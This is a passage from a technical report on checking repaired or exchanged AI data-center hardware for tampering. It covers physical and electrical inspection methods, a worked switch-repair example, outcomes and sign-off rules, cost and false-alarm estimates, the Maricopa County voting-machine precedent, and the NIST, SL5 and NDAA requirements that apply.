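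An attacker who knows about the test could evade it by giving an implant its own battery, powering it from a data line, or placing it beside the capacitors that steady the supply voltage. In a simulation of the last option, measurements at a single point away from the implant reached at most 52.3% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Measuring between points on either side of the implant worked better, but doubling the number of capacitors reduced accuracy. GPU boards have so many capacitors that the test would probably be less sensitive on them than on the boards in the table.

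A replacement the operator has never owned has no earlier curve to compare with. *Parasitic Circus* (2024) suggests calculating the expected curve from the board's design files instead. Its simulated curves distinguished genuine boards from altered and counterfeit ones. Operators don't have these files for a GPU board, but a vendor could calculate the curve and share only the result.

In *ChipletQuake*, Monfared, Safa and Tajik (2025) moved the measuring circuit inside a chip. The circuit detected changes to neighboring chips in the same package and to the silicon layer connecting them, including inactive malicious circuits. The method currently needs a programmable chip whose owner can add sensors. GPU owners can't add sensors to their chips, so only the manufacturer could offer a similar test.

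### Power draw and signal timing

A unit's power use while it runs a fixed task can also reveal changes. Thummala and colleagues recorded the power use of a small microcontroller as it encrypted data, and trained a model only on recordings of clean firmware. With its threshold set for 1% false alarms, the model flagged 93.2% of 2,000 recordings of firmware that contained four malicious changes.

Results for the individual changes varied much more, with 1,000 recordings of each. The model flagged every recording when the change was an extra computation designed to run only on certain inputs, 99.8% when it was an added delay, 52.6% when it flipped one bit of the output, and none when it was a hidden command. The researchers expected the model to miss the hidden command because it never ran during the test.

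Even so, this is weak evidence that the method would work on servers. All the recordings came from one chip in one session, and the changes were to firmware, not hardware. The model also rated the recordings with the hidden command as more normal than the clean ones. If the two sets had looked the same to the model, their ratings would have been mixed together. Conditions may have drifted between recordings, which could also have helped the model detect the other changes.

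False alarms would be a problem even if the headline figures held for whole units. Suppose one of 1,000 returned units has an implant. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about ten clean units and, usually, the altered one, so about ten of the 11 alarms would be false. The test would still be useful if it cut the number of units to X-ray from 1,000 to about 11, but staff couldn't reject a unit on this result alone.

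A small implant might draw a tenth of a watt, which would be too little to notice among the hundreds of watts an idle GPU tray uses. Staff are more likely to detect it if they measure the unit on standby power, when little more than the BMC is running. The new firmware from the previous step also changes power use, so they should compare the unit with an accepted one that runs the same version.

Signal timing is more relevant to interposers. The survey of digital manufacturing notes that a circuit able to edit data may delay even the data it leaves unchanged. A signal takes roughly seven trillionths of a second to cross a millimeter of circuit board, and laboratory instruments can measure delays of that size. But a reseated connector or a new board revision also changes the timing slightly, so a timing test is most useful on a connection that the repair didn't touch.

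### Radio monitoring

Radio waves inside a metal case bounce off everything in it, so a new object changes the signal that reaches a receiver. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this on a running Dell server in *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021). They placed two antennas inside the server and recorded the normal signal between them. Over ten days, a robot repeatedly lowered a one-millimeter-thick metal needle through holes in the lid to a depth of 40 millimeters, while the processors switched between idling and full load.

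With the alarm level set to avoid any false alarms, a laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, and radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108. These results are strong for areas the radio waves reached well, but the researchers left out about 50 of the 170 positions the needle could reach, most of them in a part of the case that the antennas covered poorly. Objects close to the walls were also harder to detect, and the underside of the main board was probably unprotected.

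Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, followed this up with a desktop computer, a thinner needle and 250 positions. They wanted to use a much narrower band of radio frequencies, which would make regulatory approval easier, but the narrower band made the system sensitive to a moving fan. When the fan started, the false alarm rate rose from zero to 83%. Raising the alarm threshold stopped the false alarms, but the system then missed 77% of the needle insertions.

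The researchers added a panel of 64 small computer-switched reflectors and searched for a setting in which the fan barely affected the signal. False alarms fell to 2.4%, with 20% of insertions missed. Secretly changing the settings also makes it harder for an attacker to hide tampering with a false signal.

Neither study tested liquid cooling. A liquid-cooled tray has fewer fans, which should help, but water-based coolant absorbs radio waves, so draining a tray for shipping would change its reading. Vents and cable openings may also let signals in and out.

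Regular maintenance is the greater obstacle. Moving one cable changes the signal, so the operator has to record a new reference after each repair. That reference will include any implant the technician left behind. The monitor also needs a battery during transport. Staat and colleagues treat even a short loss of power as a possible attack, because someone could have altered the monitor.

Radio monitoring could therefore protect an accepted spare on a shelf or a server moving between two of the operator's sites, since nobody should open either. For a unit back from a depot, it would only confirm that someone opened the case. Petrie and Aarne want protective enclosures for AI chips to work with liquid cooling, rarely raise false alarms and either permit maintenance or tolerate some failed hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues,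 2025) lists tamper protection against well-resourced attackers among the problems that still need research.

### What inspection can break

Inspection can damage a working machine. Static electricity can destroy a chip without leaving a mark, and dense connectors can be plugged in only a limited number of times. A badly refitted heat sink can cause a GPU to overheat weeks later, and a badly refitted coolant connection can leak onto the tray below. If one opening in 200 damaged a tray, an operator who opened 12 trays a day would damage about two a month. Routine opening could easily do more harm than it prevents by finding a rare implant.

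X-rays carry a smaller risk. A high dose can corrupt the firmware in flash memory, so staff should ask the vendor for a dose limit and measure the firmware again after the X-ray.

The vendor's written permission should list the exact steps allowed, such as removing the lid, lifting a network card or taking an X-ray, to protect the warranty. Load tests before and after the inspection help show which faults were already there. If the vendor does not allow staff to open a unit, the operator can ask for the vendor's technician to open it while staff take the photographs.

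Inspection also gives another person access to an open machine, so two people should do it together, on camera. If a unit goes to an outside X-ray laboratory, it leaves the operator's control again, and an employee should travel with it and stay during the scan. Afterwards, staff should add the new photographs, seals and weight to the baseline record. Otherwise, the next inspector could mistake traces of this inspection for tampering at the repair depot.

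### A switch with a new power board

Suppose a management switch failed and staff sent it to the vendor's depot. Before shipping it, they removed its plug-in power supplies and optics, weighed it at 9,480 grams and photographed its main board. According to the repair report, the depot replaced the internal power board with a newer revision and did nothing else. The switch has passed its identity and firmware checks.

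| Baseline item | Expected result | What the repair report must explain |
|---|---|---|
| Main-board and switch-chip identities | Same | Any change |
| Power board's serial number and revision | Different | The new numbers, and whether the board is new or refurbished |
| Weight | Changed by the difference between the two power boards | More than 5 grams left over |
| Seals on the lid | Broken | Who opened it and when |
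| Seals on the main board's heat sinks | Intact | Why someone removed a heat sink |
| Photographs of the main board | Same, except near the power connector | New solder or a changed part anywhere else |
| Impedance of the main board, with the power board unplugged | Same | Any clear change |
| Power draw when idle | Within a few percent | A larger rise |

Unplugging the power board before the impedance test removes the one part that should differ. According to Zhu and colleagues, a voltage regulator that is off disconnects the circuits on either side of it from each other. The new power board therefore shouldn't affect later measurements of circuits behind the main board's own regulators.

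The switch comes back at 9,497 grams, 17 more than before. The operator has two power boards of the new revision in its spare-part pool, and each weighs 14 grams more than the old revision. The remaining three grams are within the five-gram variation staff have seen after opening and reassembling their own switches. The weight is consistent with the report, but it doesn't rule out a very small added chip.

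Staff then open the lid. This is worth doing for any switch that a depot has opened, since it takes only minutes and the new power board has no baseline. The new board matches the two spares except for one capacitor from another manufacturer, which the vendor confirms is an approved alternative. The seals on the heat sinks are intact. But the photographs of the main board show two bright solder joints beside the management network port, 12 centimeters from the power connector.

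New solder next to a data connection is a good reason for an X-ray if the repair report doesn't mention it. So is a clear change in the main board's impedance. Before taking the X-ray, staff ask the vendor's security team for a list of all soldering done on the switch, without saying what they have seen. If they asked directly about what they had seen, a dishonest technician could invent an explanation.

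The depot answers that the technician also replaced a network port that had bent pins, and sends a photograph and a part number. If the explanation is right, the port should carry that part number, and an X-ray should show the same pins and wiring as on an accepted switch, with nothing extra inside the port's metal shell. Staff X-ray that corner of both switches in about half an hour and find only small differences in the shape of the solder. They accept the explanation, add the new port to the baseline record and ask the depot to correct its report.

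If the X-ray had shown an extra chip or wire, staff would have left the switch unplugged and kept it as evidence. If the X-ray had shown nothing unusual but the depot couldn't explain the solder, replacing the switch might have been cheaper than a CT scan of the whole board, and staff could have kept the old switch for an investigation.

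## Deciding whether a returned unit may go back into service

The identity, firmware and physical checks rarely produce a simple pass or fail. A tray may have the right identity and approved firmware but one solder joint that the depot can't explain. Another may have a complete record except for 20 minutes when the escort was on the phone. Operators should write rules for such cases in advance, because a training team will usually be waiting for the hardware when someone has to decide.

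### Four outcomes

Each returned unit should end up with one of four outcomes:

- Return to machines that hold model weights. The unit may store or process the operator's most valuable models, or connect to machines that do.
- Return to less sensitive work. The unit may run tests, prepare data or serve publicly available models, on a network with no route to the weights.
- Further inspection. The unit stays in quarantine while staff try to answer a specific question by a set date.
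- Retirement. The unit never goes back into service, and the operator destroys it, returns it to the vendor or keeps it as evidence.

The distinction between machines that hold model weights and machines that do less sensitive work matters only as far as their networks are separated. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict form of separation. This draft from a nonprofit task force, often called SL5 (Security Level 5), aims to protect AI companies against the most capable states. Machines with direct access to protected models sit in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a larger network that has no outside connections. Lower-risk models and many experiments run outside the enclaves.

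Before a repaired management switch returns to service, it needs the same evidence as a machine that stores model weights. The switch stores no weights itself, but whoever controls it may be able to reach every server that does. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) recommends giving the management network the highest level of protection because an attack there can spread across the cluster.

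The evidence depends on whether the same unit came back, the vendor sent a different one, or a technician worked on it on site.

| Outcome | Same unit | Exchanged unit | Unit touched on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that hold weights | Identity and firmware match; staff have confirmed an explanation for every difference from the baseline | Identity matches a manifest the vendor sent separately; firmware matches; the hardware looks like accepted units of the same revision | Firmware and settings match; parts match the work order; a competent escort watched the whole visit |
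| Less sensitive work | Identity and firmware match, but staff couldn't confirm the explanation for a minor difference | Certificate and firmware are genuine, but the vendor sent no manifest | Firmware and settings match, but the supervision had a gap |
| Further inspection | A check fails, or something changed outside the declared repair | Identity differs from the manifest, or a part sold as new shows wear | The logs show an unknown device, or a serial number changed without a work order |
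| Retirement | Staff confirm an alteration, or can't settle the question at a reasonable cost | The same | The same, for every part the technician could reach |

Good results in one check can't replace a missing check of another kind, but staff can often make up for the missing check later. If an escort missed part of a visit, staff can still approve the server for model weights after opening it and comparing it with its baseline photographs.

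Less sensitive work can use only a limited number of doubtful units. Suppose it occupies 10% of a cluster of 25,000 four-GPU trays, or 2,500 trays. If all 4,500 trays that return each year under the planning rate went there, they would fill it in less than seven months. If one in ten went there, filling it would take more than five years, about as long as the hardware stays useful. A cluster where every GPU trains the same secret model has no less sensitive work, so staff have to resolve the doubt or retire the unit.

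### Who signs

The person who repaired a unit shouldn't approve its return. A dishonest technician would approve an altered machine, but honest mistakes are a more common reason for the rule. A technician who wrongly believes they restored every setting will still believe it when they fill in the approval form. Repair teams may also have targets for how quickly machines return to service. The vendor's technician can confirm what work was done, but shouldn't decide whether the unit goes back into service either.

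The employee who runs the checks should record the results and leave the decision to someone in security who took no part in the repair and doesn't report to the repair manager. For machines that hold model weights, a second person who is responsible for the models should sign off too. An operator with a small team can ask someone at another site to review the reports and photographs.

NIST calls a two-person rule of this kind dual authorization and suggests rotating the people involved to make collusion harder. Thiergart and colleagues emphasize using it for operations on protected models and their encryption keys, but let each operator list the actions that require it. An operator should add returning hardware to service to that list.

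The two signatures should be enforced technically, because a paper form is much easier to skip late at night. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft also known as SP 800-239, recommends a technical mechanism that requires a person's final approval for critical actions, such as releasing a model for use. The same mechanism could withhold a returned machine's credentials until both people have signed, much as Google's jobs wait for attestation.

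At 12 units a day, signers will start approving records without reading them. The operator can test for this by occasionally inserting a record with a deliberate error, such as a firmware version that doesn't match the reference, and seeing whether anyone rejects it. The operator can also let software approve clean units for less sensitive work, so that people spend their time on the doubtful ones.

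### Limiting and watching a unit after its return

A unit that passes could still contain an implant, so the operator should limit what an implant could do. Thiergart and colleagues propose a hardware limit on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave, low enough that stealing the weights would take too long to be practical even if nobody noticed the attempt. The limit only works if the model is much larger than the outputs that legitimately leave the enclave.

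It also does not protect credentials, which are small enough to get through quickly. A returned unit should therefore receive its own credentials, valid for a few hours and only for the job it is running. Shared passwords would remove this protection.

An implant with its own radio would bypass the network limit. For machines that process protected models in the enclaves, Thiergart and colleagues require shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. Few operators have such racks today, and the draft treats them as something to plan for years ahead.

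Monitoring a returned unit's traffic is most practical on the management network. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that monitoring methods used on ordinary corporate networks may not handle the volume of data between GPUs. A BMC normally exchanges small amounts of data with a few known computers, so staff can block all its other connections and log each attempt to make one.

If staff watch each unit for 90 days, about 1,100 units will be under observation at any time, so software has to do most of the monitoring. Silence for 90 days is only weak evidence that a unit is uncompromised, as the NSA's beacon in Syria showed, so the network restrictions should stay in place after that period.

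Observation can also reveal calculation errors. Guo and Tomlinson warn about silent data corruption, in which a chip miscalculates without reporting an error. Staff can have a returned GPU repeat calculations whose answers are known and check the results. This will mostly find poor repairs, since a sabotage implant could detect the test and stay idle. Repeating a small random share of the GPU's real work on another machine and comparing the results is harder to evade.

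### Staff and quarantine space

The example below uses the earlier 100,000-GPU cluster and assumes that every return involves a four-GPU tray. Only the number of GPUs per tray comes from a published source.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Returned units | 4,500 a year | Assumption, from the planning rate of 4.5% |
| Routine checks | 15 person-minutes per unit | Assumption |
| Units that staff open | One fifth | Assumption |
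| Extra work on an opened unit | Two person-hours | Assumption |
| Working time of one employee | 1,800 hours a year | Assumption |
| Quarantine | Two days | Assumption |
| GPUs per tray | Four | Lenovo Press, for the GB300 NVL72 |

Routine checks take 1,125 hours a year (4,500 × 0.25). Opening 900 units takes another 1,800 hours. The total is 2,925 hours, or about 1.6 full-time staff.

The 15-minute estimate is optimistic and is realistic only with a good deal of automation, because examining seals, weighing the unit and starting the firmware update take longer than that by hand. At 30 minutes per unit, with two people at each opening, the total doubles to 5,850 hours, or a little over three staff. Opening every unit under the same assumptions would take about 11 staff.

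These figures cover only the time spent working on units, not the time staff spend on duty waiting for them. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees, however few units arrive. Most operators will spend less by checking units during the day and using accepted spares at night.

About 12.3 units arrive each day, so a two-day quarantine holds about 25 trays, or 100 GPUs, which is 0.1% of the cluster. Because failures don't arrive evenly, a quarantine area with exactly 25 places would be full about half the time. With 35 places, it would overflow only about 2% of the time if failures are independent. Two NVL72 racks hold roughly that many trays, but each tray needs its own isolated network connection as well as power and cooling.

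Staff should open every unit with an unexplained difference, plus a random selection of the rest. If they opened only suspicious units, an attacker whose implant passed the routine checks would face no further risk of discovery.

### Why most alarms will be false

With so many units, most alarms will be false even if the checks are accurate. Suppose the checks wrongly flag 1% of clean units, one of the 4,500 units is altered each year, and the checks catch half of such alterations. None of these figures comes from experience with AI servers.

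On these assumptions, staff will see about 45 false alarms a year and one real alarm every two years. The chance that a given alarm is real is

0.5 / (45 + 0.5) ≈ 1.1%

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how many units attackers alter. It would be about 10% if they altered ten a year, and about 0.1% if they altered one every ten years. A company that few states care about should therefore expect almost every alarm to be false, though it still has to investigate them.

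A pass also lowers the chance that a unit is altered by only about half, from 1 in 4,500 to about 1 in 8,900, because the checks miss half of all alterations.

A second check of a different kind helps much more than repeating the first. Suppose staff follow up each alarm with an inspection that wrongly flags 5% of clean units and catches 90% of altered ones. That would leave about 2.3 false alarms and 0.45 real ones a year, so the chance that an alarm is real would rise to about 17%. This works only if the two checks fail for different reasons. A new board revision, for example, could change both the impedance and the photographs, setting off both alarms on a clean unit.

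### Responding to a failed check

Since almost all alarms are false, the response should start small and grow with the evidence.

| Evidence | Expected cases | What staff do | Effect on the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unexplained result | About 45 a year | Save the evidence; repeat the check; test a known-good unit | None, because a spare takes the unit's place |
| A different kind of check also fails | Two or three a year | Seal the unit; X-ray it or take it apart; recheck other units from the same depot | Fewer spares for a few days |
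| Staff confirm an alteration | Very rare | Keep the unit as evidence; remove the depot's other units from weight-holding machines; bring in outside investigators | Jobs on those machines move or stop |
| The altered unit was active in production | Rarer still | Cut outgoing connections; revoke credentials; examine what the unit could reach | The whole cluster may have to stop |

Stopping the cluster for every alarm would be too expensive. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, one lost day costs $7.2 million, and 45 lost days cost $324 million. The Foundation for American Innovation lists the cost of lost computing time among the factors that complicate decisions about containing an attack. An operator that hasn't decided in advance when to stop the cluster may therefore overreact to a firmware mismatch or keep running during a real attack.

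Most alarms should occur in quarantine, where the unit isn't doing any work. If one occurs after the unit returns to service, staff can remove only that machine. Guo and Tomlinson describe software that lets a training job continue after a node fails, and operators can treat a suspect machine like a failed one. Staff should disconnect its network ports first but leave the power on while they copy its logs and memory, since cutting the power erases some of the evidence.

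If an altered unit was active during training, the operator also has to decide which saved copies of the model (checkpoints) to trust. The safest option is to go back to one from before the unit joined, so the operator should know which checkpoint that is and keep it.

Hardware kept as evidence needs the same seals, photographs and custody log as hardware on its way to a depot. Staff shouldn't return it to the vendor under the normal returns procedure, even if the vendor threatens to bill for it, because losing the only proof of an attack is much worse than paying for one tray.

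Rechecking other units from the same depot is one of the most useful steps, because anyone who altered one unit may well have altered others. If four depots share the work equally, each returns about 94 units a month. Staff can repeat the firmware checks on these remotely and open only the units with unusual results. The records should also let staff search by technician, carrier and batch of parts, since the depot may not be the source of the alteration.

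Several alarms from one depot can be a coincidence. With 45 false alarms a year spread over four depots, each depot will have about one a month, and two in the same month is normal. Five in a month would happen by chance at one or another of the four only about once every seven years. Such a cluster may still have an innocent cause, such as a new firmware version the depot had just begun installing, but it justifies a closer look before more of the depot's units go near the weights.

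Further inspection also needs a deadline, perhaps ten working days. Otherwise the quarantine area will fill with units that nobody wants to approve or write off. When the deadline passes, the signers assign the unit to less sensitive work, retire it, or write down why they need more time.

### What it costs to check a unit or retire it

Re-verification is cheap compared with the hardware. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 2,925 hours cost $292,500 a year, or $65 per unit. Keeping trays in quarantine and damaging them when they are opened both cost more. If a tray is worth $200,000, the 25 trays in quarantine tie up $5 million, or $1 million a year when spread over five years. If one opening in 200 ruins a tray, 900 openings a year ruin four or five trays worth about $900,000, though a warranty might cover some of them.

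Together this comes to about $2.2 million a year, or $490 per tray, roughly 0.25% of a tray's price. Retiring all 4,500 trays would cost $900 million, and the replacements would still need checks because each would be a returned unit without a baseline.

For a single doubtful tray, retirement can make sense. The break-even point is the price of the tray divided by the chance that it is altered:

| What staff know | Chance that the tray is altered | Retirement pays if an alteration would cost more than |
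|---|---|---|
| It passed every check | 1 in 8,900 | $1.8 billion |
| One check failed | 1.1% | $18 million |
| A different check failed too | 17% | $1.2 million |

These thresholds are only a rough guide because they depend on the guess of one altered unit a year. Even so, a leading AI developer should probably be quick to retire a tray that has failed two different checks. After one failure, it should first run a second check, which costs a few hundred dollars. Moving the tray to less sensitive work is often better than retiring or rechecking it, since this keeps most of the tray's value and removes most of the danger to the weights.

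Staff should replace a doubtful $200 cable from accepted stock, because two hours of inspection cost as much as the cable. They might spend a few hours inspecting a $2,000 network card before giving up on it.

### Maricopa County's voting machines

In 2021, Maricopa County in Arizona retired hundreds of voting machines because they had left official custody. Republicans in the state senate, who were reviewing the county's 2020 election, had subpoenaed the machines and given them to contractors led by Cyber Ninjas, according to KYMA's *Maricopa County seeks reimbursement for new voting machines* (2021).

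Arizona's secretary of state then urged the county not to use the machines again. In her letter, *Subpoenaed Election Equipment*, Hobbs (2021) wrote that election officials didn't know what the contractors had done with them. The contractors hadn't let any election official or expert observer from the secretary's office stay with the equipment throughout, and had provided no continuous video of it. Hobbs added that even a costly forensic examination might not find every problem. The letter covered only the machines that had left the county's control. Other machines of the same models, which had stayed in its control, remained in use.

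Hobbs reported that every expert her office consulted, including those at the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, advised against reuse. CISA's own statement was more cautious. Talking Points Memo's *AZ SoS Says Maricopa Election Equipment Shouldn’t Be Used Again* quotes a spokesperson as saying that if custody has been compromised, "the safest practice is to decommission and replace those systems", but that election officials are best placed to decide. CISA's advice therefore left the decision to state and county officials.

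Maricopa County (2021) announced on June 28 that it would not use the machines in any future election. The replacements cost about $2.8 million. ABC15's *Replacing election equipment given to Arizona election audit will cost $2.8 million* reports that this included $1,732,500 for 385 precinct ballot counters at $4,500 each. Stone's *Maricopa County commits nearly $3M to replace voting equipment after audit* reports that the rest paid for nine central counters and related hardware. The county had leased the old machines, so it had to buy them to retire them.

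The county also had a practical reason to replace the precinct counters. When the county board voted, the senate still had them because of a dispute over passwords, and the county had to run an election for about 1.2 million voters in November.

Nobody had shown that the contractors altered anything. The chairman of the county board called the machines "perfectly good" and said they had passed every accuracy test since 2019, according to the Washington Examiner. Those tests can't show what happened after the county handed the machines over. The senate president said the machines were undamaged and Hobbs had been wrong to decertify them, FOX 10 Phoenix reported. The county claimed the $2.8 million from the senate but later dropped the claim in a settlement.

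The county's reasoning applies well to AI hardware that disappears and comes back without any record, such as a tray recovered after a truck theft. An operator would have good reason to keep that tray away from model weights permanently. The operator could still use identical trays that never left custody, as the county did with its voting machines.

The comparison with Maricopa's voting machines is much weaker for ordinary repairs, partly because of price. At $100 an hour, 45 hours of inspection cost as much as a new precinct counter, so examining each one thoroughly could easily have cost more than replacing it. The same inspection would cost about 2% of the price of a $200,000 tray. Maricopa also faced the problem once, while a large AI cluster faces it 12 times a day. A depot that returns a tray can supply a repair report and seal numbers, whereas Hobbs complained that Cyber Ninjas had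 not fully disclosed what it did.

An AI operator can also move a doubtful GPU to less sensitive work, whereas the county had no less important use for a doubtful ballot counter. Elections also depend on public confidence, so a machine that voters distrust causes trouble even if nobody tampered with it. On the other hand, officials can recount paper ballots by hand if they doubt a machine, while a company can't get stolen weights back. That is an argument for being nearly as strict as Maricopa with the most sensitive machines.

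### What an assessor can require

No standard yet sets out when a repaired AI server may return to service. An assessor has to combine general rules with whatever the operator has promised in its contracts and procedures.

NIST's control SR-10 is the closest fit. It requires an organization to inspect chosen components for tampering at random, at set intervals, or when something suggests a problem. NIST says the control applies to components removed from areas the organization controls, and that changed packaging or a different seller can be a reason to inspect. This clearly covers depot repairs, and most exchanges should qualify because the replacement comes from outside. A server that a technician opened on site never left the controlled area, so the operator should list such visits as a reason for inspection.

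SR-10 lets the operator choose which components to inspect and when. An operator could satisfy the wording by inspecting a few servers each year, yet miss nearly every repair. An assessor should look for a commitment to inspect every unit that returns from outside custody and every unit an outside technician opened, and to inspect a random selection of them more deeply.

In the guidance that the SL5 draft adds to SR-10, Thiergart and colleagues ask operators to inspect critical hardware before its initial use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. A replacement unit is new to the operator, so it needs an inspection before use. However, an operator could argue that a tray returned from a depot has already had its initial use and can wait for the next periodic inspection. NIST's discussion of SR-10 counts against that reading, but a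 later version of the draft should mention repairs explicitly.

The draft, version 0.1 from March 2026, contains none of NIST's maintenance controls. It covers only measures that take years to prepare and relies on existing government baselines for most of the rest. The draft alone would give an assessor no rules for maintenance tools or remote diagnostics, so the assessor would also need NIST's maintenance controls and SR-11(2).

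In areas that house the protected network, the draft requires two authorized people to be present at all times and an employee with the highest clearance to escort every vendor continuously. It also bans cameras and microphones there, as part of a rule against devices for video meetings and similar uses. An operator who wants to film repairs should settle with the assessor whether a wired camera above the workbench is allowed.

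Guo and Tomlinson's July 2026 draft is useful mainly as official recognition of the problem. It warns that attackers, including states, target servers, accelerators and network equipment to install backdoors, and that hardware in AI data centers fails daily or even hourly. But it leaves supply-chain and personnel security to a separate initiative and has no procedure for repaired hardware. NIST is working on these subjects with others, and its agenda for a July workshop included a session on the supply chain and talks on several other standards for AI data centers (NIST, 2026).

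US defense contractors may eventually face binding rules. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) orders the defense department to develop a security framework for the AI systems it acquires and then require contractors to follow it. The framework must cover tampering, theft and supply-chain risks, including counterfeit parts. Its strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, but the department must also weigh the harm of slowing AI development.

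Section 1513 doesn't mention repairs. Its definition of covered technology lists source code, model weights, data, software and "all associated components", which could include servers. The requirements would apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department, so they would probably affect a repair depot only through its customer's contract.

The framework has no deadline. The law required only a progress report to Congress by June 16, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The framework is supposed to extend existing programs such as CMMC, which checks how defense contractors protect sensitive information and is under review. The department suspended CMMC's next phase, which was due on November 10 (SecurityInfoWatch, *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program*, 2026). In September, officials were still studying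 industry comments on the reform (Harper, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, 2026). Contractors must still meet the existing NIST requirements for sensitive information, and contracts can still call for self-assessments, under a memo from the Department of War (2026).

Until such rules exist, an assessor can use the operator's own paperwork to look for returned units that skipped the checks. The sample should come from carrier receipts, vendor invoices and visitor logs, not from the operator's list of checked units, because a unit that skipped the checks won't be on that list. If 10% of returned units skipped them, a random sample of 20 would include at least one about 88% of the time. If 5% did, the chance drops to 64%, so a larger sample is worthwhile.

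For each unit in the sample, the operator should be able to produce:

- the work order, with custody records for every hand-over or technician's visit;
- the baseline record from before the repair and the updated one from afterwards;
- the vendor's repair report or shipping manifest;
- the signed firmware report, with the reference measurements staff used;
- photographs, weights, seal numbers and any X-rays;
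- every failed check, including those that staff later explained;
- the outcome, the reasons for it, the names of the signers and the time they signed;
- the machine's credentials log, showing that it received none before that time.
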